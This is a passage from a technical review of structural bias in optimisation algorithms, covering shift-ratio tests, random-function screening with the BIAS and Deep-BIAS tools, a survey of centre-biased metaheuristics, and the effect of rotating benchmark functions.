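| F11 Griewank | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1,250,000 |
| F12 Penalized 1 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 337,000,000 |
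| F13 Penalized 2 | 5.46 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| **Geometric mean** | **1.29** | **0.97** | **1.03** | **3.95** | **73,600** |

The Runge Kutta optimizer clearly fails. It beats L-SHADE on six of the original functions, draws on four and loses on three, but it loses on all thirteen shifted functions. It still beats Kůdela's differential evolution on eleven of the shifted functions. A high score therefore means that the method's results depend on where the optimum is, but a biased method can still be better than a weak unbiased one.

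The floor of $10^{-8}$ keeps the test from comparing digits that don't matter. L-SHADE solves Sphere in both versions, so its ratio is 1. Without the floor, errors of $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-20}$ would give a ratio of ten billion, and an error of exactly zero would make the division impossible. The floor also largely determines the size of a biased method's score. Nine of the Runge Kutta optimizer's thirteen original errors are at the floor, and if the floor were 0.0001, its score would drop from 73,600 to about 240. The verdict would be the same, but the score is a poor measure of how much worse the method performs after the shift. On Sphere, the optimizer has a ratio of 130 even though its shifted error is 0.0000013, which is still an excellent result.

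The test can also miss a biased optimiser. If the optimiser solves both versions of a function within the budget, both results are recorded at the floor, so their ratio is 1.

The geometric mean limits the influence of a single extreme ratio. The satin bowerbird optimizer has a ratio of 49,500 on Schwefel 2.22, which would raise the ordinary average of its ratios to about 3,800. Schwefel 2.22 adds the sum of the 30 coordinates' absolute values to their product, and the product greatly magnifies small differences. The two errors behind the ratio correspond to typical distances from the optimum of about 3.2 and 4.6 per coordinate. Kůdela acknowledges that the ratio could be a fluke, and he doesn't label the method as biased, given its geometric mean of 3.95. But twelve of its thirteen ratios are above 1, which suggests a mild dependence on location.

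The threshold of 10 is lenient towards such cases. An optimiser whose error grows tenfold on all eight functions with a central optimum, and stays the same on the other five, scores 4.1 and passes. It would fail only if its error grew 42-fold on each of the eight. The threshold is lenient because the ratios are noisy with only 20 runs. The bee colony's ratios range from 0.19 to 9.86, although it shows no sign of bias overall.

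Schwefel 2.26 acts as a control because its optimum is far from the centre in both versions, moving from about 421 to 321 in each coordinate. All five methods have ratios between 0.86 and 1.17 on it. If shifting alone made a function harder, the Runge Kutta optimizer should have performed worse here too.

The test does not detect some preferences. It moves every coordinate by the same amount, so the optimum stays on the main diagonal of the box and an optimiser that favours equal coordinates keeps its advantage. The functions also remain aligned with the axes. The threshold flags only optimisers that do worse after the shift. In Kůdela's larger sample, a memetic algorithm, which combines an evolutionary method with local search, scored 0.0017, meaning that its errors were typically about 600 times smaller after the shift. This also suggests that location matters to it.

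### Separating zero from the centre

The shift ratio cannot distinguish origin bias from centre bias, because all thirteen boxes are symmetric about zero. Telling them apart requires a box that is not centred on zero, like the one Xu and colleagues used. If the box runs from −50 to 150, one can place the optimum in turn at 0, at the midpoint of 50, and at 100. Unusually low errors at 50 indicate centre bias. Lower errors at 0 than at 100 indicate origin bias, since the two points are equally far from the midpoint.

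Generalising from a few such experiments is risky. Kononova and colleagues describe an early study that changed the search domains of three test problems and found that an unusual variant of particle swarm optimisation was biased towards the origin. The study suggested that all population-based methods share this bias, but other researchers disputed the results and largely dismissed them.

Walden and Buzdalov (2024), in *A Simple Statistical Test Against Origin-Biased Metaheuristics*, put the competing locations into a single function. Kudela, Bäck and colleagues (2026), in *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation*, describe the method as examining algorithms on perfectly symmetrical problems with two different local optima. For example, if a function has two equally deep bowls in the lopsided box above, one at 0 and one at 100, an optimiser with no preference for zero should end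 in each about half the time. If 18 of 20 runs ended at 0, the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance, in either direction, would be about 1 in 2,500.

This kind of test needs few runs and no arbitrary threshold for error size. However, it would not detect centre bias with the bowls placed as in the example, because both are equally far from the midpoint.

### A function that returns random numbers

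All these tests measure the combined effect of the function and the algorithm. To isolate the algorithm, Kononova and colleagues introduced the random function on which their genetic algorithm drifted towards the centre. It is called $f_0$:

$$f_0:[0,1]^n\to[0,1],\qquad f_0(x)\ \text{is a new uniform random number at every evaluation}$$

The value of $f_0$ does not depend on position, and evaluating the same point twice gives two different values. Most optimisers use function values mainly to rank candidates, so on $f_0$ they rank them at random. Selection, mixing, mutation and the repair of points outside the search region work as usual. If the best points from many separate runs cluster somewhere, the algorithm must have caused it.

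Kononova and colleagues prove that if an optimiser draws $N$ independent points from the same distribution and their values are random, each point has a $1/N$ chance of being the best. The best point therefore follows the distribution the points were drawn from, so pure random search over the box is equally likely to end anywhere in it. The proof doesn't cover algorithms whose later points depend on earlier ones. For these, an even spread is the standard that an ideal unbiased search should meet.

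A flawed random number generator could also produce clusters, and $f_0$ has no real function values to mask them. To check for this, Kononova and colleagues compared sequences of 100,000 numbers from their Java generator with sequences derived from atmospheric noise. They found no significant difference in correlations at the intervals at which their algorithms use the numbers.

Kononova and colleagues adopt the range from 0 to 1 "without loss of generality", which is fair for an algorithm that behaves the same way in every box, but not for one biased towards the origin. Zero is a corner of this box, so an origin-biased algorithm would tend to pile up its points at the lower bounds, whereas in a box from −100 to 100 it would gather them at the centre. The 0 to 1 box therefore separates origin bias from centre bias, but someone who sees only the result might mistake origin bias for a fault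 in how the program repairs points that fall outside the box.

### From inspection by eye to 39 statistical tests

In the first studies, researchers judged the results by eye. They drew a vertical line for each variable and marked the final coordinate from every run on it, so that clusters and gaps stood out. This takes a lot of work with hundreds of algorithms, and people disagree about faint patterns.

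Statistical tests are faster than visual inspection but miss some bias that is obvious in a plot. Vermetten, Kononova and colleagues (2021), in *Is there Anisotropy in Structural Bias?*, ran 313 configurations 100 times each on $f_0$ with 30 variables and applied the Anderson–Darling test, a standard test of whether a sample fits a given distribution. For one version of differential evolution, the plot showed a clear preference for the centre in all 30 variables, but the test detected it in only a few. For another method, the test detected no bias despite heavy clustering and large gaps. Vermetten and colleagues conclude that no single test works for every type of bias. Kononova, Caraffini and colleagues (2020), in *Can Single Solution Optimisation Methods Be Structurally Biased?*, also found that visual inspection and a statistical test did not fully agree for methods that maintain only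 one solution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another standard check, can miss an algorithm that avoids the bounds. It compares the proportion of points below each value with the proportion expected under a uniform distribution. Suppose an algorithm spreads its final points evenly between 0.05 and 0.95 on an interval from 0 to 1. The two proportions then differ by at most 0.05, but with 100 points the test needs a difference of about 0.16 to reject uniformity at the 1 per cent level. A test of the sample's range does far better, because 100 points drawn uniformly from the whole interval would all fall between 0.05 and 0.95 only about 3 times in 100,000.

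*BIAS* (Vermetten, van Stein and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines 39 tests in a software toolbox. Thirty-six examine one variable at a time, using features such as the largest and smallest values, the gaps between neighbouring points or the distance to the nearest bound. The other three examine several variables together. One measures mutual information, or how much one coordinate reveals about another. This is useful for an optimiser that ends at random places along the main diagonal, because each coordinate is evenly spread on its own.

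Running so many tests risks false alarms. A single test at the 1 per cent level, applied to 30 variables, has a 26 per cent chance of rejecting uniformity for at least one of them even if all are uniform. The toolbox corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, and reports bias only if some test rejects uniformity for about a tenth of the variables, or three out of 30. In 10,000 simulated samples without bias, Vermetten and colleagues recorded only two cases in which a test rejected uniformity for three variables.

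If the toolbox detects bias, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicts the type of bias from the pattern of rejections. Vermetten and colleagues trained the forest on artificial samples from ten kinds of biased distribution. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a classifier finds more cases of each type and mislabels fewer others. The forest scored 0.51 at naming the exact distribution and 0.70 at naming one of five broader types: centre, bounds, clusters, gaps and discretisation (points fall on a limited set of values). The scores exclude samples that no test rejected, so they do not measure how often the toolbox misses bias.

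van Stein, Caraffini and colleagues (2023), in *Deep-BIAS*, replaced the tests with a neural network. It receives the final values of one variable, sorted from smallest to largest, and gives a probability for each of five labels: uniform, centre, bounds, gaps or clusters, and discretisation. They generated 160,000 artificial samples, half of them uniform, and trained on 80 per cent. With 600 points per sample, the network had an F1 score of 0.95 on the rest. Its most common error was to call a biased sample uniform.

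The scores of 0.95 and 0.70 are not comparable. The network has to recognise uniform samples as well as types of bias, and it treats gaps and clusters as one type. Van Stein and colleagues also removed five settings whose samples were often indistinguishable from uniform ones. The random forest's score also covers samples of only 30, 50 or 100 points. A direct comparison used 1,890 biased and 1,890 unbiased samples for each of four numbers of variables. Deep-BIAS missed far fewer biased samples but raised slightly more false alarms, and its overall F1 score was only slightly higher.

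The two tools also make different errors. Clipping can make several runs end at exactly the same value, on a bound, which never happens with a uniform distribution. Many of the 39 tests detect this easily, but the network often misses it. In another case, the network detected a slight concentration near the centre that was too weak for the corrected tests. Van Stein and colleagues recommend the original toolbox for deciding whether an algorithm is biased, and Deep-BIAS for judging the type and strength of the bias. Both sets of accuracy figures come from artificial distributions. Accuracy cannot be calculated for real optimisers because their true bias is unknown.

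### Problems with two objectives

Many design problems have two conflicting goals, such as making a roof stiff and keeping its cost low. An optimiser for such problems returns a set of compromises, called non-dominated points. A point is non-dominated if no other point found is at least as good on both goals and better on one.

Kudela and colleagues extended the random-function approach to this setting. Returning two independent random numbers would be too simple, because the goals would not conflict and only about 10 of 10,000 random points would be non-dominated. They designed eleven problems, most of which calculate their two values as

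$$g_1=a,\qquad g_2=h(a)+r\,z^2$$

where $a$ is a uniform random number, $z$ is a random number from a bell-shaped distribution, and $h$ is a curve that sets the shape of the best compromises. A smaller $r$ puts more points close to the curve. By adjusting it, they made about 1, 3 or 10 per cent of a sample of 10,000 non-dominated. In the most extreme problem $g_2$ is simply $-a$, and every point is non-dominated. None of these values depends on the position.

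They ran 120 algorithms from a software library on the eleven problems, with 2 and 10 variables, 30,000 evaluations and 100 runs each. From each run's set they drew one point at random and gave these points to the BIAS toolbox. They also used a cheaper chi-squared test, which pools all the coordinates into one list, sorts them into, say, 20 equal bins and calculates

$$\chi^2=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{(n_k-E)^2}{E}$$

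where $n_k$ is the number of values in bin $k$ and $E$ the number expected. With 100 runs and 10 variables, $E$ is 50. Pooling gives the test more data, but opposite preferences in different variables can cancel out.

As the share of non-dominated points rose, the algorithms favoured the bounds more strongly and their points clustered more. The shape of the curve made no meaningful difference to the bias. Kudela and colleagues suspect that the algorithms often favour the bounds because the library clips outside points to the bounds by default.

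They also found that an even spread across runs can hide clustering within each run. The algorithm NNIA appeared almost unbiased by every measure of location, yet the final population of a typical run was tightly clustered. The clusters presumably lay in different places each time, so the search had no overall bias towards one region but covered little of the box in any one run.

### Why the approaches can give opposite verdicts

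The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation both pass the shift-ratio test in Kůdela's sample, with scores of 1.02 and 0.97, but Kononova and colleagues found both biased on $f_0$. The two studies used different implementations, but both results can be correct. On $f_0$, even a weak preference accumulates over the run because nothing counteracts it, whereas on Sphere or Rastrigin the function values can easily outweigh it.

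A shift test can also detect a bias that a test on $f_0$ misses. Suppose an ordinary differential evolution program had one extra line that evaluated the midpoint of the box and stored the result, without using it in the search. Based on the errors in Kůdela's table, its shift-ratio score would rise from 0.97 to roughly 95,000. On $f_0$, the midpoint would be the best of 50,000 evaluations in only one run out of 50,000, so a test with 100 runs would almost certainly miss the change. The grey wolf optimiser poses a subtler version of this problem. Much of its advantage at zero comes from its shrinking steps, which need an optimum to approach, and $f_0$ has none.

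The function $f_0$ also gives little feedback to algorithms that learn from their progress. In a run of 300,000 evaluations, the best value so far improves only about 13 times on average, mostly near the start. An algorithm that shortens its steps after every failure might soon stop moving and end near its starting point, which would look like an absence of bias. Kudela and colleagues acknowledge that a test on random functions assumes an algorithm still takes reasonable steps on a function it was not designed for, and they say this is untrue of adaptive or learning-heavy methods.

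Bias on $f_0$ is therefore a warning about an algorithm's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that performance suffers. Kudela and colleagues do cite a study of CMA-ES variants in which components that cause bias led to different performance on closely related problems, depending partly on where the optimum lay. They leave open when bias is harmful, neutral or useful.

The approaches take similar computing effort but different numbers of runs. Kůdela's test takes 520 runs per method, 20 for each of 26 functions, or 26 million evaluations. Twenty runs per function are enough because the effects it is designed to detect are very large. On $f_0$, each run yields only one final point, and Vermetten and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs, preferably 100. At 300,000 evaluations per run, that makes 15 to 30 million evaluations. A test of that size can still miss mild bias, and even 600 runs do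 not guarantee that every type will be detected. Run length also matters, because bias in differential evolution, once it appears, keeps growing until the run ends. Two tests of the same algorithm on $f_0$ are therefore comparable only if they use the same evaluation budget.

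## How common centre bias is and how far it distorts rankings

Early reports of centre bias each concerned a particular algorithm. Kůdela noticed the problem while comparing evolutionary algorithms, according to Brno University of Technology, where he works. He found only two earlier cases in the literature, both in criticisms of individual publications, and came to believe that the problem was systemic. To test this, he needed to find out how many methods have the bias and how well they perform when the optimum is away from the centre.

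### Seven recent methods against two old ones

Kůdela (2022), in *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*, examined seven recent methods from respected journals, all biased towards the centre. He compared them with two of the oldest methods in evolutionary computation on shifted functions and more advanced benchmark problems. Only one consistently beat the two old methods. Three performed about as well, two did very badly, and the worst was barely better than random search.

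Kůdela picked seven methods that contain the bias, so the experiment gives no estimate of how common it is. It does show that a method that does well on centred functions may do badly on others. All seven find central optima easily, but on other problems they ranged from better than the old methods to having almost no search ability.

### A survey of 90 methods

In 2023 Kůdela applied the shift-ratio test to 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022, using code from the Python library mealpy and from MathWorks. He found centre bias in 47 of them, or 52 per cent. Most of the 47 scored far above the threshold of 10, and their median score was about 226,000. The whale optimization algorithm scored 1,870, Harris hawks optimisation 162,000 and the grey wolf optimiser 889,000. The arithmetic optimization algorithm scored highest, at 10 billion.

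The share of biased methods rises steeply with the year of publication:

| Year of publication | Methods tested | Score above 10 | Score above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2011 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012–2018 | 28 | 13 | 8 |
| 2019–2022 | 39 | 34 | 29 |

The earliest biased method in the sample is teaching-learning-based optimisation from 2012, with a score of 31,900. Wind driven optimisation followed in 2013 with a score of 49, and the grey wolf optimiser in 2014. The bias probably appeared in the field before 2012. Kůdela tested only the original version of each method, but *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* reports that many other versions of older methods also exploited central optima.

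The 52 per cent figure also depends on which methods had code available. Campelo and Aranha's catalogue listed more than 250 methods at the time, and the ones programmers chose to add to a library are probably better known than the rest. Kůdela suspects the problem would have looked worse if he had included the many "improved" variants of existing methods, but he did not test them.

The 47 methods are not independent cases either. Kůdela attributes 20 of them to the group of Mirjalili, Gandomi and Heidari, while most other authors have only one or two. However, Mirjalili also designed or co-designed four methods in the sample that pass the test: moth-flame, antlion, multi-verse and grasshopper optimisation, with scores from 0.17 to 3.4. This mixture looks more like an accidental effect of particular formulas than deliberate exploitation of central optima, which one would expect to see in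 all his methods.

The bias also appears in methods without animal metaphors. Some of the highest scores belong to methods with a mathematical theme, including the arithmetic and gradient-based optimizers. The Runge Kutta optimizer, which Ahmadianfar and colleagues introduced as a metaphor-free alternative, is also among the 47, although their abstract criticised other methods' "biased verification methods on easy problems".

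### Threshold, settings and code

The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but few methods are close to it. The count would rise from 47 to 49 with a threshold of 5, and fall to 41 with 100 and 37 with 1,000. Only five methods score between 7 and 13, and with 20 runs per function their classification could easily change. The high scores are much more reliable. A fluke on one function cannot explain a geometric mean of 1,000, because if the other twelve ratios were 1, that function's ratio would have to be $10^{39}$.

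Unsuitable parameter settings are a bigger problem for comparisons between methods than for the shift ratio, which compares a method with itself under the same settings. For example, the artificial bee colony had a mean error of 5,190 on Sphere, against 0.038 for differential evolution, probably because of a problem with its settings or code. It passed the test because it performed about equally badly after the shift. Settings could still matter if they strengthen an otherwise negligible bias, as they do in differential evolution. Xu and colleagues later flagged 149 of 325 human-designed methods, but their study cannot settle this point because it also used the libraries' default settings.

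A more serious doubt is that two programs with the same name may not do the same thing. In a test on a shifted Sphere function with five variables, Xu and colleagues got an error of 0.001 from one library's grey wolf optimiser and 6,500 from another's. Each of Kůdela's scores therefore applies strictly to the program he ran, and the published formula has to be examined before the method is blamed.

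The published formula for the grey wolf optimiser explains its bias. *Further Commentary on the Sooty Tern Optimization Algorithm and Tunicate Swarm Algorithm* (2025) traces those two algorithms' preference for zero, which Kůdela had demonstrated by experiment, to design flaws. The reading list *More about metaphor-based algorithms* includes critiques by Deng and Liu of the whale, chimp and arithmetic methods, which Kůdela had also flagged.

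The designers of the flagged methods appear not to have replied in print to either of Kůdela's papers. Their best defence is probably that a high score does not make a method bad, and Kůdela's data partly support this.

### What the scores do to a ranking

Kůdela concludes that methods with centre bias "cannot be considered as efficient algorithms" and that developing them further is futile. That is too strong, since one of his seven methods had consistently beaten the old pair the year before. The Runge Kutta optimizer isn't a bad method either, as the geometric means of the errors over the thirteen functions show:

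| Method | Original functions | Shifted functions |
|---|---|---|
| Runge Kutta optimizer | 0.0000023 | 0.17 |
| L-SHADE | 0.000054 | 0.000056 |
| Differential evolution | 14 | 13 |

The Runge Kutta optimizer's typical error is 24 times smaller than L-SHADE's on the original functions, but about 3,000 times larger after the shift. A researcher who used only the original functions would wrongly rank the Runge Kutta optimizer far ahead of L-SHADE. The Runge Kutta optimizer still comfortably beats this version of differential evolution.

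The arithmetic optimization algorithm has no such excuse. Kůdela published only its score, but that is enough for a lower bound on its shifted errors. No original error can count as less than $10^{-8}$, so a score of $10^{10}$ means that the geometric mean of the shifted errors is at least

$$10^{10}\times 10^{-8}=100$$

which is more than seven times the figure for differential evolution. By the same calculation, battle royale optimization, with the second-highest score, has a typical shifted error of at least 26. Both methods therefore do worse than differential evolution after a shift of only 10 per cent of the box's width.

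This calculation works only for the most extreme scores. A method that scores 100,000 could be excellent, with shifted errors of around 0.001, or it could be poor. Errors on the shifted functions are a better guide to how good a method is.

### The grey wolf optimiser after 2019

The grey wolf optimiser is a test case for whether researchers respond when someone exposes a defect. In their 2019 analysis, Liu and colleagues warned that other algorithms share its flaw. They had found no way to repair the grey wolf optimiser, so they offered a procedure for checking new methods instead.

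Others, including Tsai, proposed repairs. *A greedy non‐hierarchical grey wolf optimizer for real‐world optimization* removed the ranking of the wolves into leaders and followers and reported that this largely eliminated the defect. But Kůdela noted in 2023 that researchers were still including the original algorithm in numerical comparisons, even on functions with central optima.

That practice can distort a comparison in either direction. On centred functions, the grey wolf optimiser has an unfair advantage, so a sound new method may look worthless beside it. On shifted functions it is much weaker, so a new method can beat this famous rival without being especially good.

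New methods with the same kind of bias also kept appearing. In Kůdela's sample, 24 of the 26 methods from 2020 to 2022 are biased. Some of their designers had probably finished their work before the 2019 paper became known, but 11 of the 12 methods from 2021 and 2022 are also biased.

Criticism of other methods has had a similarly weak effect. In 2022, Kůdela published a commentary on the sooty tern and tunicate swarm algorithms in the journal where both had appeared. According to *Further Commentary on the Sooty Tern Optimization Algorithm and Tunicate Swarm Algorithm*, the 2022 commentary has received orders of magnitude fewer citations than the methods it criticised. Part of that gap is normal, since people who use a method cite the paper that introduced it and have no reason to cite a warning they haven't seen. Still, a newcomer who follows citations is far more likely to find the method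 than the warning.

### Harris hawks in building design

Ambrosini measured the effect of centre bias on a ranking that designers might use. He ran eleven optimisers 30 times on each of eight classic functions, six of which have their optimum at the centre of the box. With 30 variables, Harris hawks optimisation came first with a mean rank of 1.6, and Ambrosini's hybrid, MERLIN, came third with 3.0.

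He then moved each optimum to a random point in the central 80 per cent of the box and rotated the functions. He left out Schwefel 2.26 because rotation does not leave it intact. On all seven remaining functions, Harris hawks now came last and MERLIN came first. On Rastrigin, the median result of Harris hawks went from 10.5, among the best of the eleven algorithms, to 339, the worst.

Ambrosini shifted and rotated the functions together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated in most of his results. Sphere is an exception, because rotating a perfectly round bowl about its lowest point leaves it unchanged. On the transformed Sphere, Harris hawks had a median error of 88, compared with 32 for the next-worst optimiser and 0.21 for MERLIN. The shift alone must have caused Harris hawks' poor result. Kůdela's score of 162,000 for Harris hawks, from a test without rotation, supports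 this conclusion.

Ambrosini also ran Harris hawks with a modified schedule that prolongs its exploratory phase. He later found that this change made the algorithm worse on ten of seventeen problems and better on none. He used the modified schedule on both the centred and the transformed functions, so it doesn't explain the fall between them, but the standard version might have finished last less often. Ambrosini also has an interest in MERLIN's success, although Harris hawks would have finished last even without MERLIN in the comparison.

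The bias also affected a selector in Ambrosini's software that switches between several algorithms during a run, including Harris hawks. The selector came second on the centred functions with 30 variables, with a mean rank of 2.5, but its mean rank worsened to 9.9 on the transformed ones. A user might never learn that its good results came from a biased method.

Harris hawks did poorly on the building-performance problem as well, with the worst median on all three objectives. Its median for overheating was 33.7 hours a year, against 17.3 for the best optimiser. It did better on the concrete roof, where the centre of the search domain, with every height at its midpoint, is a flat roof that sags by 85.4 centimetres. In 15 minutes, Harris hawks reduced this to a median of 1.39 centimetres, which placed it tenth of sixteen. The leaders reached 0.70, while the genetic algorithm in Galapagos, a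 standard tool in the design software, reached 2.79. These figures are rough, with five runs per optimiser, but they suggest that the method can search away from the centre when the centre is a bad enough solution.

### Screenings on random functions

Kůdela's survey mostly covers methods that their designers presented as new. Screenings with the random function $f_0$ have covered better-established methods, in many configurations. Vermetten and colleagues applied their BIAS toolbox to 432 configurations, run on 30 variables with up to 300,000 evaluations per run. These were 195 versions of differential evolution, 96 genetic algorithms, 81 compact algorithms (which replace the population with a simple probability model) and 60 methods that maintain a single solution.

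They report that the bias was mostly towards the centre or towards a limited set of values, but give no overall share of biased configurations. Their charts show bias in 44 of the 96 genetic algorithms and 35 of the 60 single-solution methods. The genetic algorithms form a clear pattern:

| Treatment of points outside the box | Crossover that blends the parents | Crossover that copies each coordinate from one parent |
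|---|---|---|
| Clip to the bound | 12 of 12 biased | 12 of 12 biased |
| Wrap around | 10 of 12 biased | 0 of 12 biased |
| Redraw from a bell-shaped distribution at the bound | 10 of 12 biased | 0 of 12 biased |
| Discard | 0 of 12 biased | 0 of 12 biased |

Clipping therefore produced detectable bias with either crossover, while the other two repairs did so only with blending. Vermetten and colleagues had only 50 runs for each genetic algorithm, so the tests may have missed weaker biases, including some in the last row.

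van Stein and colleagues used Deep-BIAS to screen 336 configurations. Their set has the same composition as the earlier one without the genetic algorithms, so it adds a second detector more than new evidence about how common bias is. For the single-solution methods, the two tools mostly agreed on whether a configuration was biased but often disagreed on the type.

### Biased versions of a good optimiser

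CMA-ES is a strong optimiser but, by the $f_0$ test, usually biased. It came second to MERLIN on Ambrosini's transformed functions with 30 variables. Vermetten, Caraffini and colleagues (2022), in *Using Structural Bias to Analyse the Behaviour of Modular CMA-ES*, tested 1,620 CMA-ES configurations and found structural bias in 90.3 per cent, most often towards the centre. Reflecting points outside the bounds back inside gave the lowest share of biased configurations. Starting the search at a random point instead of the centre made the bias less severe.

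Vermetten and colleagues then tested whether the bias affected performance by running 30 of the configurations on the 24 BBOB functions with five variables. They compared results on the instances whose optima are closest to the centre with results on those whose optima are farthest away. The centre-biased configurations did not do clearly better on the first group, as they should have if centre bias mattered much. However, even unbiased configurations performed differently on different instances of the same function, which made any effect of the bias hard to isolate.

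van Stein, Thomson and Kononova (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance*, controlled the position of the optimum more directly. They classified 435,456 configurations with Deep-BIAS, which labelled 82 per cent as centre-biased, 9 per cent as unbiased and 5 per cent as biased towards the bounds. From the clearest cases they selected 56 by eye: 20 biased towards the bounds, 19 towards the centre, 7 towards both, and 10 with no visible bias.

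Their test functions had two variables and blended Sphere with one of four more rugged BBOB functions. Each of the four pairs was blended in 51 proportions, with the optimum at the centre, near a corner, near the middle of one edge, or at a random point. This gave 204 functions per pair and 816 in total. Each configuration ran 30 times on each function, with 5,000 evaluations per run.

Contrary to expectation, the types of configuration did not each do best where their bias pointed. On three of the four function pairs, the bounds-biased and centre-biased configurations were among the best when the optimum was at the centre. When the optimum was near a corner or an edge, the centre-biased configurations did best, followed by the unbiased ones. The configurations with both biases were the worst overall.

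Van Stein and colleagues attribute this surprising result to clipping. All the configurations most confidently classed as biased towards the bounds use it. On $f_0$ nothing draws the search inwards, so clipped points accumulate on the bounds. On a function with a central optimum, the search moves inwards, so few points leave the box and clipping rarely happens. If the optimum is near a bound, clipping happens often, and some of the runs they inspected got stuck there. They left a statistical analysis of this explanation for later work.

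A label from the $f_0$ test is therefore a poor guide to where an optimiser will do well, at least for CMA-ES in two dimensions. The groups differed in settings other than bias, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of bias. The random positions were also fairly central, between −2 and 2 in each coordinate of a region from −4 to 4, so the outer three-quarters of the region's area went untested except at its edges.

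## Problems aligned with the coordinate axes, and what rotation shows

Shifting a function moves its optimum but leaves the function aligned with the coordinate axes. An optimiser can therefore pass Kůdela's shift test even if its low errors depend on test functions that can be searched one variable at a time. Rotating the function removes this advantage.

### Separable and ill-conditioned functions

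A function is separable if the best value of each variable does not depend on the values of the others. Most separable test functions, including Sphere and Rastrigin, are sums of terms that contain one variable each. Ackley is not such a sum, but it is still separable because both of its exponential terms are smallest when a coordinate is zero, whatever the other coordinates are. A separable function of 30 variables can be solved as 30 one-variable problems, so the effort grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

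A function is ill-conditioned if it is far more sensitive to movement in some directions than in others. For a bowl with elliptical contours, the condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which equals the square of the ratio of the ellipse's length to its width. Auger, Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms*, put the usual threshold for ill-conditioning at $10^5$ and report having seen practical problems with values as high as $10^{10}$.

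A small example shows how the two properties interact:

$$f(x)=x_1^2+100\,x_2^2$$

The condition number is 100, so the contours are ten times as long as they are wide. A line search finds the lowest point along a given line. One line search along each axis solves this problem, because the first sets $x_1$ to zero and the second sets $x_2$ to zero.

Rotating the function by 45 degrees gives

$$f(x)=50.5\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)-99\,x_1x_2$$

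The valley has the same shape but now runs diagonally. For any fixed $x_2$, the best $x_1$ is $\tfrac{99}{101}x_2$, and the same holds with the variables exchanged. Each line search therefore brings the point only about 2 per cent closer to the optimum, and coming a thousand times closer takes

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(101/99)}\approx 345$$

line searches. With a condition number of 10,000 it would take about 34,500. Two line searches would still be enough if one ran along the valley and the other across it, so the rotation has made the function harder only for methods that depend on the axes.

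### Operations that depend on the axes

Many genetic algorithms change each of the $n$ variables with probability about $1/n$, so a typical mutation alters a single variable. For a candidate on the floor of the rotated valley at (1, 1), where the error is 2, changing $x_1$ alone reduces the error only if the new value is between about 0.96 and 1. At the corresponding point of the unrotated function, (1.41, 0), any new $x_1$ between −1.41 and 1.41 reduces the error, an interval about 70 times as wide.

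Crossover that copies each coordinate from one parent or the other has a similar weakness. The points (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both lie on the floor of the rotated valley, with errors of 2 and 0.5. Crossing them can produce a child at (1, 0.5), which lies on the valley's side and has an error of 13.6.

Particle swarm optimisation depends on the coordinate system because the standard method scales the pull towards good earlier positions by a separate random factor for each coordinate. If a good position lies along one axis from the particle, the pull moves the particle only along that axis. If it lies diagonally, the two coordinates move by different random amounts and the particle can land anywhere in a rectangle. Hansen and colleagues conclude that a swarm can become long and narrow only along an axis, so it cannot adapt its shape to a diagonal valley.

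Using one random factor for all coordinates would remove the dependence on the coordinate axes, but the particles' paths then tend to collapse into a narrow subspace, and the search performs poorly. Hansen and colleagues describe a compromise by Wilke and others that rotates the difference vectors by small random angles. This keeps the swarm diverse and preserves rotation invariance, so the algorithm performs identically on a function and on its rotated version.

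Repairing points that fall outside the box can also give an algorithm an advantage on problems aligned with the axes. Vodopija, Tušar and Filipič (2018), in *Comparing Black-Box Differential Evolution and Classic Differential Evolution*, investigated why a variant designed to be rotation-invariant still did slightly better on an unrotated ellipsoid than on a rotated one. Their program redrew any coordinate outside the bounds at random and left the others alone, which amounts to a jump parallel to an axis. With 20 variables, about 26 per cent of new points needed this repair. When they removed the bounds, the difference between the two ellipsoids disappeared.

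### Salomon's analysis of genetic algorithms

Salomon (1996), in *Re-evaluating genetic algorithm performance under coordinate rotation of benchmark functions*, showed that most of the widely used test functions had independent variables. On these functions, the effort of many genetic algorithms grows as $n\ln n$. Optimising the variables one after another would take effort proportional to $n$. The extra factor of $\ln n$ arises because the algorithm picks variables at random and returns to some before it has reached others. Salomon also found that the usual designs and settings of genetic algorithms, which change one variable at a time, were optimal for independent variables and so suited these test functions.

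On functions with many local optima, rotation can at worst make the effort of an algorithm with a low mutation rate grow as fast as $n^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Price, Storn and Lampinen (2005), in *Differential Evolution*, illustrate this with two pits that lie diagonally from each other. A candidate in the shallower pit can reach the deeper one only by changing both variables at once. If an escape requires changing all $n$ variables at once, a mutation at rate $1/n$ does this with probability $(1/n)^n$. For 30 variables, the average wait would be about $2\times10^{44}$ mutations. Salomon later showed that such a search can take longer than random search.

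According to Price and colleagues, the winning method at the First International Contest on Evolutionary Optimization in 1996 explicitly relied on the contest functions being separable. They have an interest in this account, since Price and Storn had invented differential evolution and entered it in the contest, where it finished third. But they also concede that differential evolution benefits from separability when its settings make it change few variables at a time.

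### Particle swarms against CMA-ES

Hansen and colleagues measured the effect of rotation on a standard particle swarm and on CMA-ES. They used functions with 10 to 40 variables, gave each run up to 10 million evaluations and drew a new random rotation for each of 21 runs. Their main test function was an ellipsoid, the many-variable version of the example above, with condition numbers from 1 to $10^{10}$.

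The particle swarm solved the unrotated ellipsoid at every condition number and needed up to four times fewer evaluations than CMA-ES. The later journal version, *Impacts of invariance in search* (Hansen, Ros and colleagues, 2011), gives a factor of up to five. On the rotated ellipsoid, the number of evaluations the particle swarm needed grew roughly in proportion to the condition number, as it did for the axis-by-axis line searches, while CMA-ES performed as before. At a condition number slightly above 10,000, CMA-ES was about a thousand times faster than the particle swarm.

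The particle swarm lost ground on all the other functions too:

| Function | Effect of rotation on the particle swarm |
|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, condition number 100 | About 4 times slower |
| Ellipsoid, condition number 10,000 | More than 100 times slower |
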